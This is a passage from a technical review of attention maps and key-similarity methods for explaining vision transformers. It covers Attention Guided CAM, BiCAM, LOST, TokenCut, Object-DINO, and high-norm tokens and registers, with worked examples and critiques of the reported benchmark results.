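L^c=\sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{heads}}\operatorname{sigmoid}(s)\odot\operatorname{ReLU}(\alpha^c)
$$

Here, s is the class token's row of raw scores, and αᶜ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the corresponding softmax weights. ReLU sets negative gradients to zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two rows patch by patch. Leem and Seo compute the gradient for an earlier layer through the residual connections, which bypass the attention of the later layers.

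On ViT-Base, they compared the method with rollout and with a relevance-propagation method, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs. They scaled each map from 0 to 1 and thresholded it at 0.5 to produce boxes. The table gives the intersection over union with the true boxes, excluding images that the model misclassified.

| Images | Rollout | Relevance propagation | Attention Guided CAM |
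|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.360 | 0.203 | 0.521 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012, one class | 0.165 | 0.157 | 0.534 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012, several classes | 0.098 | 0.122 | 0.375 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.310 | 0.200 | 0.584 |

The lead is large, but the ImageNet score itself is less impressive. If the object's box fills about 59 per cent of these photographs, as it did in Nishankar and colleagues' ImageNet images, a box around the entire picture would score about 0.59 and beat all three methods. Pixel accuracy is a better sign that the map contains real information, because Attention Guided CAM scores 0.73, while marking every pixel as object would score about 0.59.

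The results also don't show how much of the gain comes from the sigmoid. Leem and Seo compare softmax with sigmoid in a picture and in plots of the resulting values, but they give no score for their own method using softmax instead. The methods in the table differ in many other ways, including how they treat gradients.

The fixed cut at 0.5 favours maps with low contrast. In the five-patch example, scaling the weights and cutting them at 0.5 leaves only the fifth patch, however well the weights rank the others. On ImageNet, the relevance-propagation maps have a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.22, so they mark little besides the object but miss most of it, as one would expect if the cut were too high for them. Attention Guided CAM has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.63.

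Attention Guided CAM has a much smaller lead in a perturbation test, which depends only on how the pixels are ranked. The test removes pixels twice, once with the most relevant first and once with the least relevant first, and measures the area between the two curves of predicted probability. Attention Guided CAM scores 0.369, relevance propagation 0.340 and rollout 0.269. So Attention Guided CAM seems to rank pixels somewhat better than relevance propagation, but contrast probably explains much of its far larger lead in box overlap.

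### How much contrast alone can do

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) comes close to providing the missing comparison. Its method, BiCAM, also starts from the class token's raw scores, but divides them by a temperature T and then applies softmax. It multiplies the resulting weights by a term that combines each patch's value vector with the gradient of the class score, then sums over the heads and the last eight of the 12 layers. The gradients come from the unaltered model, so changing T changes only the contrast of the softmax weights.

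On PASCAL VOC 2012 with ViT-B/16, that number had a large effect on localisation but a small effect on faithfulness, as measured by removing patches.

| Temperature | Intersection over union | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the model's own softmax) | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

The overlap more than triples between the first two rows, even though the model and gradients are the same. The best temperature for localisation differs from the best for faithfulness, so tuning T on bounding boxes and then presenting the map as a more faithful explanation would be a mistake.

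Su and Luo attribute the lower overlap at T = 3 to over-smoothing. That doesn't fit the other figures very well. Precision rises from 0.61 to 0.68 while recall falls from 0.59 to 0.26, so the marked area must have shrunk. Perhaps the other factor in the product, which T does not smooth, begins to dominate once the attention is nearly even.

Softened softmax also does about as well as the sigmoid. On the same VOC images, BiCAM's map of supporting evidence has an overlap of 0.370, and Attention Guided CAM's has 0.356. On COCO the figures are 0.297 and 0.281, and BiCAM is slightly ahead on faithfulness in both collections. (Su and Luo's ImageNet figures for Attention Guided CAM match Leem and Seo's to four decimal places, so they do not look like an independent test.) The methods differ in more than this function, so the comparison cannot establish which function is better, but it suggests that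 a method can avoid the peaks without a sigmoid.

Unlike a temperature, the sigmoid also has the weakness of depending on the arbitrary level of the scores. The table shows the sigmoid of the five scores from the first example before and after a shift of −6, which a different key bias could produce.

| Raw score | Softmax weight | Sigmoid | Sigmoid after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.881 |
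| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.731 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.002 |

The model's output and the softmax weights are the same in both cases, but the peak is visible in only one of the two sigmoid maps. When all the scores are far below zero, the sigmoid is almost an exponential, so its map is nearly the softmax map multiplied by a constant. When they are all far above zero, the sigmoid gives every patch nearly the same value, so the differences between patches come from the gradients. The overall level of the scores also determines how much each head contributes to the sum.

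Centring each row before applying the sigmoid would remove this dependence with almost no extra computation. An experiment would be needed to tell whether the boxes would get better or worse.

### The case for the weights

The obvious objection to Leem and Seo is that the model uses the softmax weights. If one background patch has 97 per cent of the weight, it supplies most of the head's output, unless its value vector is very short. A map that makes this patch look like its neighbours misrepresents where attention went.

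Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it also cannot create a peak on its own. Leem and Seo attribute the background peaks to similar pixel intensities in plain areas, but many of these peaks may be high-norm tokens, which have a different cause. A sigmoid can hide these tokens but does not remove them from the model.

The reply has force for explanations of the output too. Let g_j be the gradient of the class score y with respect to the weight of token j. The chain rule then gives the effect of a small change in that token's raw score:

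$$
\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j}=a_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k a_k\,g_k\Big)
$$

The attention weight reappears as a factor. In the first example, the first patch kept its score of 4 when the fifth patch was added, but its attention weight fell from 0.70 to 0.018. Unless the gradients grew to compensate, a small change to the patch's score would now affect the output much less, even though the score itself is the same.

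Leem and Seo anticipate the objection and argue in their supplement that their map remains faithful. They use the gradient with respect to the softmax weights to approximate the gradient with respect to the sigmoid values. This requires the ratio a_j(1 − a_j) / (G_j(1 − G_j)) to be close to 1, where G_j is the sigmoid of s_j, and they assume that it is because attention scores vary smoothly. In the four-patch example, the ratio is about 12 for the top patch and 0.05 for the bottom one. In a very smooth case, with 197 tokens whose scores are all zero, it is 0.02 for every token. The argument also drops the terms by which one token's score affects another token's weight. Each of these terms is small, but their sum for each token is as large as the term the argument keeps.

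Attention Guided CAM is therefore best seen as a useful method whose support comes from its test results. The reply doesn't rule out using it to find objects, where the map only has to cover the object. The weights are the right quantity for describing where attention went, but neither they nor the scores before softmax can support a claim about the output without a perturbation test.

Readers also need to know whether a map shows the raw scores or the softmax weights, and a caption that says only "attention" doesn't tell them. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to vision transformers, and found that most did not fully explain how they had adapted the method. They list six places in a layer as possible sources for a map, including the softmax weights but not the raw scores.

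### Changing the attention function itself

Two proposals from 2026 change softmax inside the model and retrain the network, which changes the computation as well as the map. Both are based on the idea that low scores indicate what to ignore, and that softmax loses this information by giving all low scores weights near zero. Both use softmin, which is softmax applied to the negated scores, so the lowest score gets the largest weight.

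*Inhibited Self-Attention* subtracts one from the other:

$$
a_j^{\text{inhib}}\ \propto\ \max\big(a_j-\alpha\,b_j,\ \epsilon\big),\qquad b_j=\frac{e^{-s_j}}{\sum_k e^{-s_k}}
$$

The model learns the strength α, starting from 1, and ε is a tiny positive number. The layer then rescales each row to sum to 1. With α = 1, the scores 4, 3, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.76, 0.24, 0 and 0.

The paper describes recovering "negative attention scores", but the sign of a score is arbitrary for the reason given above. Adding a constant to the whole row doesn't change softmin, just as it doesn't change softmax, so the method uses scores that are low compared with the others. For one query, b_j is proportional to 1/a_j, so with a positive α the inhibited weights rank the patches in the same order as the ordinary weights, apart from ties among patches cut to the minimum. Applied to fixed scores, the formula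 only makes the attention more concentrated. In the five-patch example, the dominant patch's share would rise from 0.974 to about 0.995.

The benefit has to come from training with the new function. In the last layer of the retrained network, the raw scores span a narrower range than in an ordinary ViT, and attention is spread more evenly over a small set of patches on the object.

As well as showing pictures, the paper measured the share of each map that fell on the object, using about 12,500 ImageNet images with object masks. (It describes this as a ratio of object to background, but the formula divides by the total.) With only the strongest parts of the maps kept, the share was more than 25 percentage points higher for the inhibited ViT-S/16 than for the ordinary one. However, these maps come from a relevance-propagation method that uses gradients, so the figure does not directly measure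 the attention weights.

The changes in the models' behaviour are smaller.

| Test (per cent) | ViT-S/16 | With inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| Accuracy on drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Worst group on Waterbirds | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Object detection on COCO (mean average precision) | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| The same objects on unnatural backgrounds | 37.5 | 38.6 |

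The Waterbirds result is the most relevant here because it tests reliance on the background, and DeiT-S gained a similar two points. A watermark test was less clear. Adding a watermark lowered accuracy by 10.0 points for the ordinary ViT-S/16 and 9.3 for the inhibited model, but this 0.7-point difference is smaller than the 0.8 points by which the ordinary model's figure varied between runs. The maps gained 25 points while the gains in these tests were about two points or less, so a cleaner map does not necessarily mean an equally large change in what the model relies on.

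Campos, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *DnA*, propose Denoising Attention, in which each head has two branches. One applies softmax to the scores of a "positive" query, while the other applies softmin to those of a "negative" query. The branches share their keys but have separate value vectors:

$$
Y=\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{Q^{+}K^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)V^{+}+\alpha\,\operatorname{softmin}\!\Big(\frac{Q^{-}K^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)V^{-}
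$$

The separate values are meant to prevent the loss of useful information when both branches attend to the same patch. Differential attention, an earlier design, subtracts one attention map from another but uses the same values for both. The outputs of its two branches had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.32 in Denoising Attention.

In ViT-B, the change raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.1 to 81.9 per cent. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, rose from 24.1 to 27.7 per cent. A video model improved by 0.6 to 4.0 points on two datasets of human actions. The new ViT-B has 100.7 million parameters instead of 86.6 million, but Campos and colleagues trained ordinary models of matching size and report that the extra parameters do not account for the gain.

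This is numerical evidence that the classifier is better. The claim that the new attention focuses on the right object rests on selected pictures, again made with a gradient-based method. The main experiments do not measure how well the maps locate objects.

Denoising Attention also makes the maps harder to read, because each head now has two rows of weights for the class token. Subtracting one row from the other would not show the head's net attention, since the rows multiply different value vectors and α can have either sign. A patch that is bright in the softmin map has a low score for the negative query. Whether that patch raises or lowers a class's score depends on V⁻ and later layers.

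## Building object maps from key, query and value vectors

The maps in this section compare the patches' vectors, usually their keys, with one another. They use no softmax, and they don't start from a query as attention maps and raw-score maps do. In the original DINO models, they locate objects better than the class token's attention does.

Comparing 196 patches in pairs gives 196 × 196 similarities, so drawing a map requires a rule that reduces them to one number per patch. The 2023 survey by Siméoni and colleagues shows three such maps made from the keys of DINO's last layer. The first colours every patch by its similarity to a single chosen patch. The second colours each patch by how few others it resembles. The third splits the patches into two groups and shows each patch's group.

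### LOST, step by step

LOST, the method Siméoni and colleagues published in 2021, counts how many other patches each patch resembles. It uses DINO's ViT-S/16, whose last layer has six heads. LOST joins the six keys of each patch into one vector k of 384 numbers and ignores the class token. It then links two patches if the dot product of their keys is not negative, and counts each patch's links:

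$$
w_{pq}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k_p\cdot k_q\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad d_p=\sum_q w_{pq}
$$

The count d_p is the degree of patch p. LOST picks the patch with the lowest degree as the seed, the first patch it assigns to the object.

This choice assumes that patches of the same object have positive dot products with one another and negative ones with the background, and that the object covers less of the image than the background does. An object patch then has few links because there are few other object patches.

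The seed usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object, so LOST adds more patches. It takes the 100 patches with the lowest degrees and keeps those linked to the seed. It then builds a mask from every patch in the image whose dot products with the kept patches sum to zero or more. Finally, LOST keeps the connected region of the mask that contains the seed and draws the tightest box around it.

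CorLoc on PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07) is 38.3 per cent without the expansion. Drawing the extra patches from the 50 lowest-degree patches raises it to 58.8, and the standard 100 gives 61.9. Using 200 lowers it slightly, to 61.2, so the exact number matters little once it is large enough.

The baseline score of 45.8 comes from DINO-seg, which thresholds the class token's attention in one head and draws a box around the largest connected region. The best of the six heads gives this score, and the worst gives 21.6. Choosing a head separately for each image, by how well its box agrees with the other heads' boxes, gives 46.1. LOST still leads by almost 16 points, without choosing a head.

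Part of that lead may come from the threshold. As Siméoni and colleagues describe it, DINO-seg keeps the 60 per cent of patches with the highest attention. Caron and colleagues' mask keeps the patches that together hold 60 per cent of the attention, which normally cover a much smaller area. A mask that covers more than half the image will often produce a box that is too large.

LOST's score also depends on the network. It scores 60.1 with DINO's ViT-B/16 and 55.5 with ViT-S using 8-pixel patches, but 36.8 with a convolutional network trained with DINO. With DeiT, a transformer trained on labels, it scores 16.9, although Siméoni and colleagues caution that the difference between DINO and DeiT could come from DINO's heavier image augmentation rather than its loss.

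The boxes can also serve as training labels. An ordinary object detector trained on one LOST box per image scored 65.7 on VOC07 and learned to find several objects in an image. Another detector, trained on boxes that the researchers had grouped into unnamed categories, found cats well (an average precision of 72 per cent) but almost no bottles or potted plants.

### A worked example with six patches

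Suppose an image has four background patches and two object patches, and each patch's key has only two numbers. The table gives the patches' degrees, counting each patch's link to itself.

| Patch | Key | Degree | Key plus (1, 0) | New degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background 1 | (1, 0) | 4 | (2, 0) | 6 |
| Background 2 | (1, 0.2) | 4 | (2, 0.2) | 6 |
| Background 3 | (0.9, −0.1) | 4 | (1.9, −0.1) | 6 |
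| Background 4 | (0.8, 0.1) | 4 | (1.8, 0.1) | 6 |
| Object 1 | (−0.5, 1) | 2 | (0.5, 1) | 6 |
| Object 2 | (−0.4, 0.9) | 2 | (0.6, 0.9) | 6 |

With the original keys, every dot product between an object patch and a background patch is negative. For example, the first object patch and the first background patch give −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = −0.5. The two object patches have a dot product of 1.1. Both have degree 2, so the seed is on the object whichever of them LOST picks, and the mask contains exactly these two patches.

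Adding (1, 0) to every key leaves all attention weights unchanged, as the previous section showed, so the model's output would stay the same. But every dot product is now positive, which makes all six degrees equal. Any patch can then be the seed, and the mask covers the whole image.

LOST therefore works only if training happens to leave the keys centred so that zero separates the object from the background. DINO's keys seem to meet this condition, but the attention formula doesn't guarantee it for other models.

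Later evaluations of LOST compensate with a bias, though someone has to choose its value. They scale each key to length 1, so that the dot products become cosines, and add the bias, a constant between −1 and 0, to every cosine before checking its sign. A bias of −0.8 links two patches only if their cosine is at least 0.8. In the shifted example, the cosines are above 0.98 within each group and below 0.64 between the groups, so this bias restores the degrees of 4 and 2.

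Subtracting the image's mean key from every key would remove the shift exactly, with nothing to tune. Both sets of keys in the table then give degrees of 4 and 2. Another method in the survey projects the patches' features onto their first principal component and applies a threshold. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean, so adding a constant to all the keys should not affect this method.

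### Why keys?

Siméoni and colleagues also ran LOST with other vectors from the last layer. In some of these runs, they linked patches by how well the query of each matches the key of the other. Because that match differs in the two directions, they added both:

$$
q_p\cdot k_q+k_p\cdot q_q\ \ge\ 0
$$

| Vectors used to find the seed | Vectors used for expansion and box | CorLoc on VOC07 |
|---|---|---|
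| Keys | Keys | 61.9 |
| Values | Values | 50.5 |
| Queries | Queries | 30.8 |
| Queries with keys | Queries | 30.8 |
| Queries with keys | Values | 29.9 |
| Queries with keys | Keys | 30.7 |
| Queries with keys | Queries with keys | 30.8 |

Keys score 11 points higher than values and 31 points higher than queries. Combining queries and keys is closest to what the model computes, but it does no better than using queries alone.

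The last four rows have suspiciously similar scores. Keys do well in the later steps when the seed is good, yet here they score about the same as queries. This would happen if the seed usually landed in the background and the mask then grew over most of the picture, much as in the shifted example. The sign of a query-key product also depends on the arbitrary level of the keys. The table therefore shows that zero is a good cut-off for DINO's keys and a poor one for the alternatives, but queries may still contain information about objects.

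### Cutting the patch graph in two

TokenCut, introduced in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (2022), divides all the patches at once instead of growing a region from a seed. It treats the patches as points in a graph. The weight w_pq between patches p and q is 1 if the cosine similarity of their keys is at least 0.2. Otherwise it is 0.00001, which keeps the graph connected.

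A good division should cut few strong links. Minimising the total weight of the cut links is not enough, because the cheapest cut often separates a single unusual patch from all the others. The normalised cut avoids this by comparing the cut with the size of each group:

$$
\operatorname{Ncut}(F,G)=\frac{\operatorname{cut}(F,G)}{\operatorname{vol}(F)}+\frac{\operatorname{cut}(F,G)}{\operatorname{vol}(G)}
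$$

Here F and G are the two groups, cut(F, G) is the total weight of the links between them, and vol is the sum of the degrees in a group. A very small group makes one of the denominators small and the value large.

Finding the best division exactly would take far too long for hundreds of patches. The usual approximation lets each patch have any number y_p instead of a group label, and solves

$$
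(D-W)\,y=\lambda\,D\,y
$$

where W contains the weights and D is a diagonal matrix of the degrees. The smallest solution, λ = 0, gives every patch the same number and so divides nothing. TokenCut uses the y that belongs to the second-smallest λ, known as the second eigenvector, and splits the patches at its average value. This vector can itself be drawn as a heat map.

In the six-patch example with the original keys, the second eigenvector is very nearly 1 for each background patch and −4 for each object patch. Splitting at the average, about −0.67, separates the groups correctly. The equation doesn't determine which group is the object, so TokenCut picks the group containing the entry furthest from zero, here −4, and keeps the connected region around that entry.

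That rule favours small objects. If each group is fully linked inside and almost unlinked to the other, the smaller group's entries are larger by the square of the size ratio. In this example, the object has half as many patches as the background, so its entries are four times as large. If an object covered two thirds of the picture, the background would have the larger entries and the rule would select it instead of the object.

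Shifting the keys can also break the cut. If we add (1, 0) to every key, all the cosines are above 0.2, so all the weights equal 1 and no division is better than another.

Deep Spectral Methods, also in the survey, solves the same equation but sets the cut-off for the keys at zero and adds links between patches of similar colour. It splits the eigenvector at zero and takes the smallest region as the object. All the CorLoc figures below use DINO's ViT-S/16, and those for COCO use a subset of about 20,000 images.

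| Method | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-seg (class token's attention) | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| Deep Spectral Methods | 62.7 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

TokenCut scores about seven points higher than LOST on VOC07 with the same network, so much of the quality of an object map comes from the procedure applied to the keys. *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* attributes TokenCut's success to the rich features of self-supervised transformers. This is fair, but it doesn't explain the gain over LOST, which used the same features.

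The three key-based methods in the table search for one main object and assume it is smaller than the background. These assumptions suit PASCAL better than COCO, because most PASCAL photographs contain a single large object. LOST fails when an object fills most of the picture, and it can't separate two overlapping objects of the same class.

Other methods relax one of the assumptions. MaskCut runs TokenCut repeatedly, disconnecting each object it finds before the next run, and usually stops at three objects. FOUND starts from the patch that receives the least attention from the class token, marks every patch with a similar key as background, and treats the rest as objects. It makes no assumptions about the number or size of the objects, but it relies on the class token giving the least attention to a background patch.

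Published masks often have sharper edges than the patches allow. *TokenCut* (2022), an extended version of the earlier paper, presents such masks as a strong baseline for separating the main object from its surroundings after a simple post-processing step. One such step, the bilateral solver, adjusts the mask to fit the colours and positions of the pixels. On the ECSSD image set, it raises the overlap between TokenCut's masks and the true ones from 71.2 to 77.2 per cent. This gain comes from the photograph rather than the model's vectors, so a figure about the model should show the mask before this step.

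### Beyond the last layer

LOST and TokenCut take their keys from the last layer, but other layers can do as well or better. *Foreground Guidance and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion for Unsupervised Object Discovery with Transformers* (Lin, Yang and Wang, 2022) ran LOST on VOC07 with keys from each of the last four layers of ViT-S/16. The score was 61.9 with keys from the last layer, 61.5 from the second-to-last, 62.9 from the third-to-last and 63.3 from the fourth-to-last.

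Deeper layers reportedly concentrate on the parts that best identify an object, while earlier ones cover more of its area. Combining the keys of all four layers gave 63.3, the same as the fourth layer from the end alone. That layer had 60 per cent of the weight in the mixture on VOC07, but the best weights differed between image sets and between LOST and TokenCut, so it is hard to recommend a fixed mixture for a new collection of images.

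Lin and colleagues gained slightly more by repeating the search after reducing the map's values far from the centre of the first mask. This raised the score to 63.7, or to 64.4 when combined with the mixture of layers.

Rawlekar and colleagues go further with Object-DINO, which questions the use of keys alone as well as the use of the last layer alone. For every head in every layer, it scales the patches' queries to length 1, compares them with one another and applies a softmax:

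$$
A_q=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde q\,\tilde q^{\top}}{60}\right)
$$

It does the same for the keys and the values, then averages the three matrices with equal weights. Despite its name, A_q contains similarities between queries, not the model's attention.

Cosines range from −1 to 1, so after division by 60 the largest and smallest softmax values in a row can differ by only about 3 per cent. Softmax is almost linear over such a small range, and in effect it subtracts each row's average from the cosines. In the shifted six-patch example, that subtraction alone would make the similarities positive within the two groups and negative between them. Rawlekar and colleagues compared divisors from 0.03 to 100 and got the best maps between 10 and 100.

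For each image, Object-DINO next uses k-means to group the heads of all layers into five clusters based on their averaged matrices. It treats the cluster with the most last-layer heads as the object cluster. It then combines the matrices of the heads in this cluster and passes the result to TokenCut in place of the last layer's key similarities.

| Model and method | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
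| DINOv3, TokenCut | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3, selected heads of the last layer | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| DINOv3, selected heads of all layers | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| DINOv2, TokenCut | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| DINOv2, selected heads of all layers | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |

The gains range from 3.6 to 12.4 points. In DINOv3, dropping unsuitable heads from the last layer raises the score by 0.7 to 1.5 points, and adding heads from other layers raises it by another 2.9 to 4.6. The second gain supports the claim that useful grouping exists outside the last layer.

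Rawlekar and colleagues also tried selecting the heads with only one kind of vector. On all three image sets, queries gave the lowest CorLoc, followed by values, then keys, and the average of the three gave the highest. Keys were also the best single choice in LOST's ablation. This test covers only the selection of heads, so it does not directly establish which vectors make the best final map.

The baselines that Object-DINO improves on are very low. TokenCut scored 68.8 on VOC07 with the original DINO, more than twice what Object-DINO achieves with DINOv3. The newer models are not necessarily worse at grouping patches, since *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* reports 56.2 on VOC07 for a public DINOv2 model with registers, using LOST with a tuned bias. TokenCut's cut-off of 0.2 was chosen for the original DINO and may not suit the keys of its successors. High-norm tokens, discussed in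 the next section, are another possible cause. It is unclear how much Object-DINO would add to a well-tuned set-up.

The justification for the choice of object cluster is also partly circular. Rawlekar and colleagues support the choice by observing that the selected heads are most common in the last layer, but their rule picks the cluster with the most last-layer heads. The evidence for the number of clusters is weak too, because the measure used to choose it varied only from 1.717 to 1.737 across the numbers tried.

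The test of the weights is harder to interpret because its figures don't fit the main results. CorLoc on VOC07 rose from 17.9 with 70% of the weight on keys to 19.8 with equal weights, but the main results with equal weights are 30.8 and 25.7. Equal weights may still work better than favoring keys, but the test did not include keys alone.

In larger models, the selected heads again come from several late layers. A masked autoencoder also has such heads, but its maps are noisier and include more background.

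Rawlekar and colleagues also used these maps to make language models that describe pictures less likely to mention objects that are not there. At each word, they combined the model's predictions for the original picture with its predictions for a version highlighted by Object-DINO. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 26.2 to 18.4 per cent. An earlier method reached the same figure but took about four times as long as ordinary captioning, compared with twice as long for Object-DINO. The map helps by highlighting objects for a separate model, and does not explain that model's answers.

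### Scores chosen after the fact

Recent papers often report LOST scores that are not directly comparable with the original 61.9. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* follows a now-common protocol of testing the keys, queries and values from each of the last four layers with 101 biases from −1 to 0, then reporting the best CorLoc. Choosing the best of these 1,212 settings (3 × 4 × 101) requires the annotated boxes that the method is supposed to do without.

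Such a score measures how well objects can be located from some layer of the model after tuning. It overstates how well the method would work on unlabelled images, where nobody can tell which of the 1,212 settings is right. The search is still useful because it prevents an unlucky shift of the keys from making a good model look bad. Choosing the setting on one half of the images and scoring it on the other half would keep that benefit. Siméoni and colleagues also preferred keys because keys scored best, but they compared only a handful of alternatives.

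The same paper uses this protocol to test a way of training heads to specialise by position. The method starts from DINOv2's student-and-teacher training and adds two losses that use a random box in each image. For the inside loss, the teacher receives only the contents of the box, while the student receives the whole image but can use only the five last-layer heads that attend most to the box. For the outside loss, the teacher receives the image with the box covered, and the student uses the heads that attend most to the rest of the image.

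| Training of ViT-L/16 with registers | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 45.4 |
| With the inside loss | 56.0 | 59.5 | 45.7 |
| With the outside loss | 42.0 | 47.3 | 35.1 |
| With both losses | 61.6 | 64.6 | 45.5 |

Using both losses together improves the results on the PASCAL images and makes no real difference on COCO, while using the outside loss alone makes the results considerably worse. The heads do become more specialised, in that each one attends to a smaller area on average, while together they still cover nearly as much of the image as before. ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier drops slightly, from 82.6 to 81.8 per cent.

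The gain in object discovery is fragile. When training continued from DINOv2's public weights, both losses together scored 57.0 on VOC07, the same as the ordinary DINOv2 loss. The best score from 1,212 settings in a large model, 61.6, is also slightly below what LOST achieved in 2021 with a small model and no bias.

### What the grouping means for the model

If two patches have almost identical keys in an attention head, they get almost identical raw scores from every query, so no token can attend to one much more than to the other in that head.

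Two patches can receive the same attention even if their keys differ greatly, as long as the keys differ only in a direction that doesn't affect their products with any query. Rescaling can also change the keys without changing the attention. If we multiply the second number of every key in the original example by 4 and divide the second number of every query by 4, all query-key products stay the same, and so does the attention. But the degrees of the six patches become 4, 6, 4, 6, 4 and 4, and the seed may now fall on the background. Subtracting the mean key happens to restore the degrees of 4 and 2 here, but it does not undo the rescaling.

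These examples are extreme, and keys from real DINO models evidently group objects well. But the examples show that good localisation is a property of the vectors that training produced, and doesn't by itself prove that the model relies on the same grouping. Some methods for CLIP replace the model's own attention with such similarities, which changes what the model computes.

Independent evidence indicates that transformers group patches as they process an image. Mehrani and Tsotsos argue in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention* (2023) that self-attention resembles a procedure in which similar elements reinforce one another's labels. The models they tested grouped figures in artificial displays by features such as colour. When one item differed from the rest, the attention modules generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background,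 whereas people notice the odd one out. This result differs from the earlier one for DINO, so the training method may matter. It also suggests that grouping by similarity is not the same as selecting what is important.

Feature similarity also doesn't reliably show whether two patches belong to the same object, since two cars can look alike and parts of one car can look different. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Li, Salehi and colleagues trained a small probe to tell from two patch tokens whether the patches belong to the same object. The probe was right more than 90 per cent of the time. This information was much weaker in models trained on ImageNet labels than in DINO, MAE and CLIP, which fits LOST's poor result with DeiT.

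They also removed this information from the models' internal vectors, and performance on later tasks got worse. This is better evidence than any similarity map that the models use the information, because it comes from changing the computation and observing the result. But it applies to the information their probe found in the patch tokens, not to the boundaries of a particular key-similarity map.

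## Finding and removing high-norm tokens

Many attention maps have a few isolated bright patches in plain background, such as sky or a wall, while the object stays dark. Most of these patches belong to high-norm tokens, which also act as attention sinks, drawing a large share of attention whatever the query. These tokens hold little information about their own square of the image, so their brightness is not evidence that the square matters.

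### Checking a model

The norm of a token is the length of its vector. You can check a model for high-norm tokens by running a few hundred images through it, recording the norm of every patch token after each layer, and plotting the largest and the median norm against the layer. If the model has high-norm tokens, the largest norm rises well above the median, often over just one or two layers. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, 2025) averaged the largest norm over 1,000 ImageNet images and found the jump at layer 6 in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and at layer 17 in DINOv2's ViT-L/14.

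A histogram of token norms from a late layer should show two separate groups, with the cutoff in the gap between them. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) uses a cutoff of 150 for DINOv2's ViT-G, where most patch tokens have norms below 100. Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP. Marking the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest norms instead is risky, because this marks tokens even in a model with nothing wrong.

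The last step is to mark the tokens above the cutoff on the attention map and see whether they coincide with the bright patches. For a last-layer map, the norms should come from the previous layer's output, since the last layer computes its attention from those vectors. This matters in DINOv2's ViT-L, where Jiang and colleagues found that the largest norm drops again in the last layer. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) measured norms at the last layer's output and found bright attention patches in ViT-L without high norms. They call these high-attention tokens and warn against treating the term as equivalent to high-norm tokens. The warning is sensible, but in this model the norms one layer earlier might have matched the bright patches.

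Bright patches that recur at the same positions in unrelated images are another warning sign. In the public DINOv2 model, high-norm tokens occur in vertical stripes, which Darcet and colleagues traced to how the training code resized the position embeddings. Even without the stripes, the tokens are more common near the border, where photographs usually show background.

### What the tokens contain

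Darcet and colleagues first noticed the problem because LOST did badly with DINOv2. They compared DeiT III, OpenCLIP, DINO and DINOv2 models and saw peaks in the attention maps of all except the original DINO. In DINOv2's ViT-G, 2.37 per cent of the patch tokens had norms above 150. The norms of these tokens separated from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2 model, only the three largest had such tokens.

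High-norm tokens tend to appear where a patch looks much like its four neighbours, so little information is lost if the model discards that patch's content. To find out what these tokens contain instead, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models, known as probes, on single patch tokens from ViT-G.

| Probe on one patch token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position in the image (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
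| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Type of aircraft (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Model of car (% correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 |

The high-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. In classifying aircraft and cars, one of these tokens does almost as well as the class token, which scores 87.3 and 91.5 per cent respectively. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models reuse redundant patches as working space for global information.

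*Vision Transformers Need Registers* adds a few extra tokens, called registers, to hold global information that the model would otherwise store in patch tokens. The registers join the sequence after the patch embedding, each starting from a learned vector, and are discarded at the end of the network. Four registers add less than 2 per cent to the computation, but the model has to be trained with them from the start. In DINOv2's ViT-L, one register was enough to remove the visible artefacts.

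Retraining with registers moves the high norms from the patches to the registers. In a test on aircraft, a probe on a high-norm patch was right 73.3 per cent of the time, and a probe on the register of a retrained model was right 71.1 per cent of the time. The scores for ordinary patches hardly changed.

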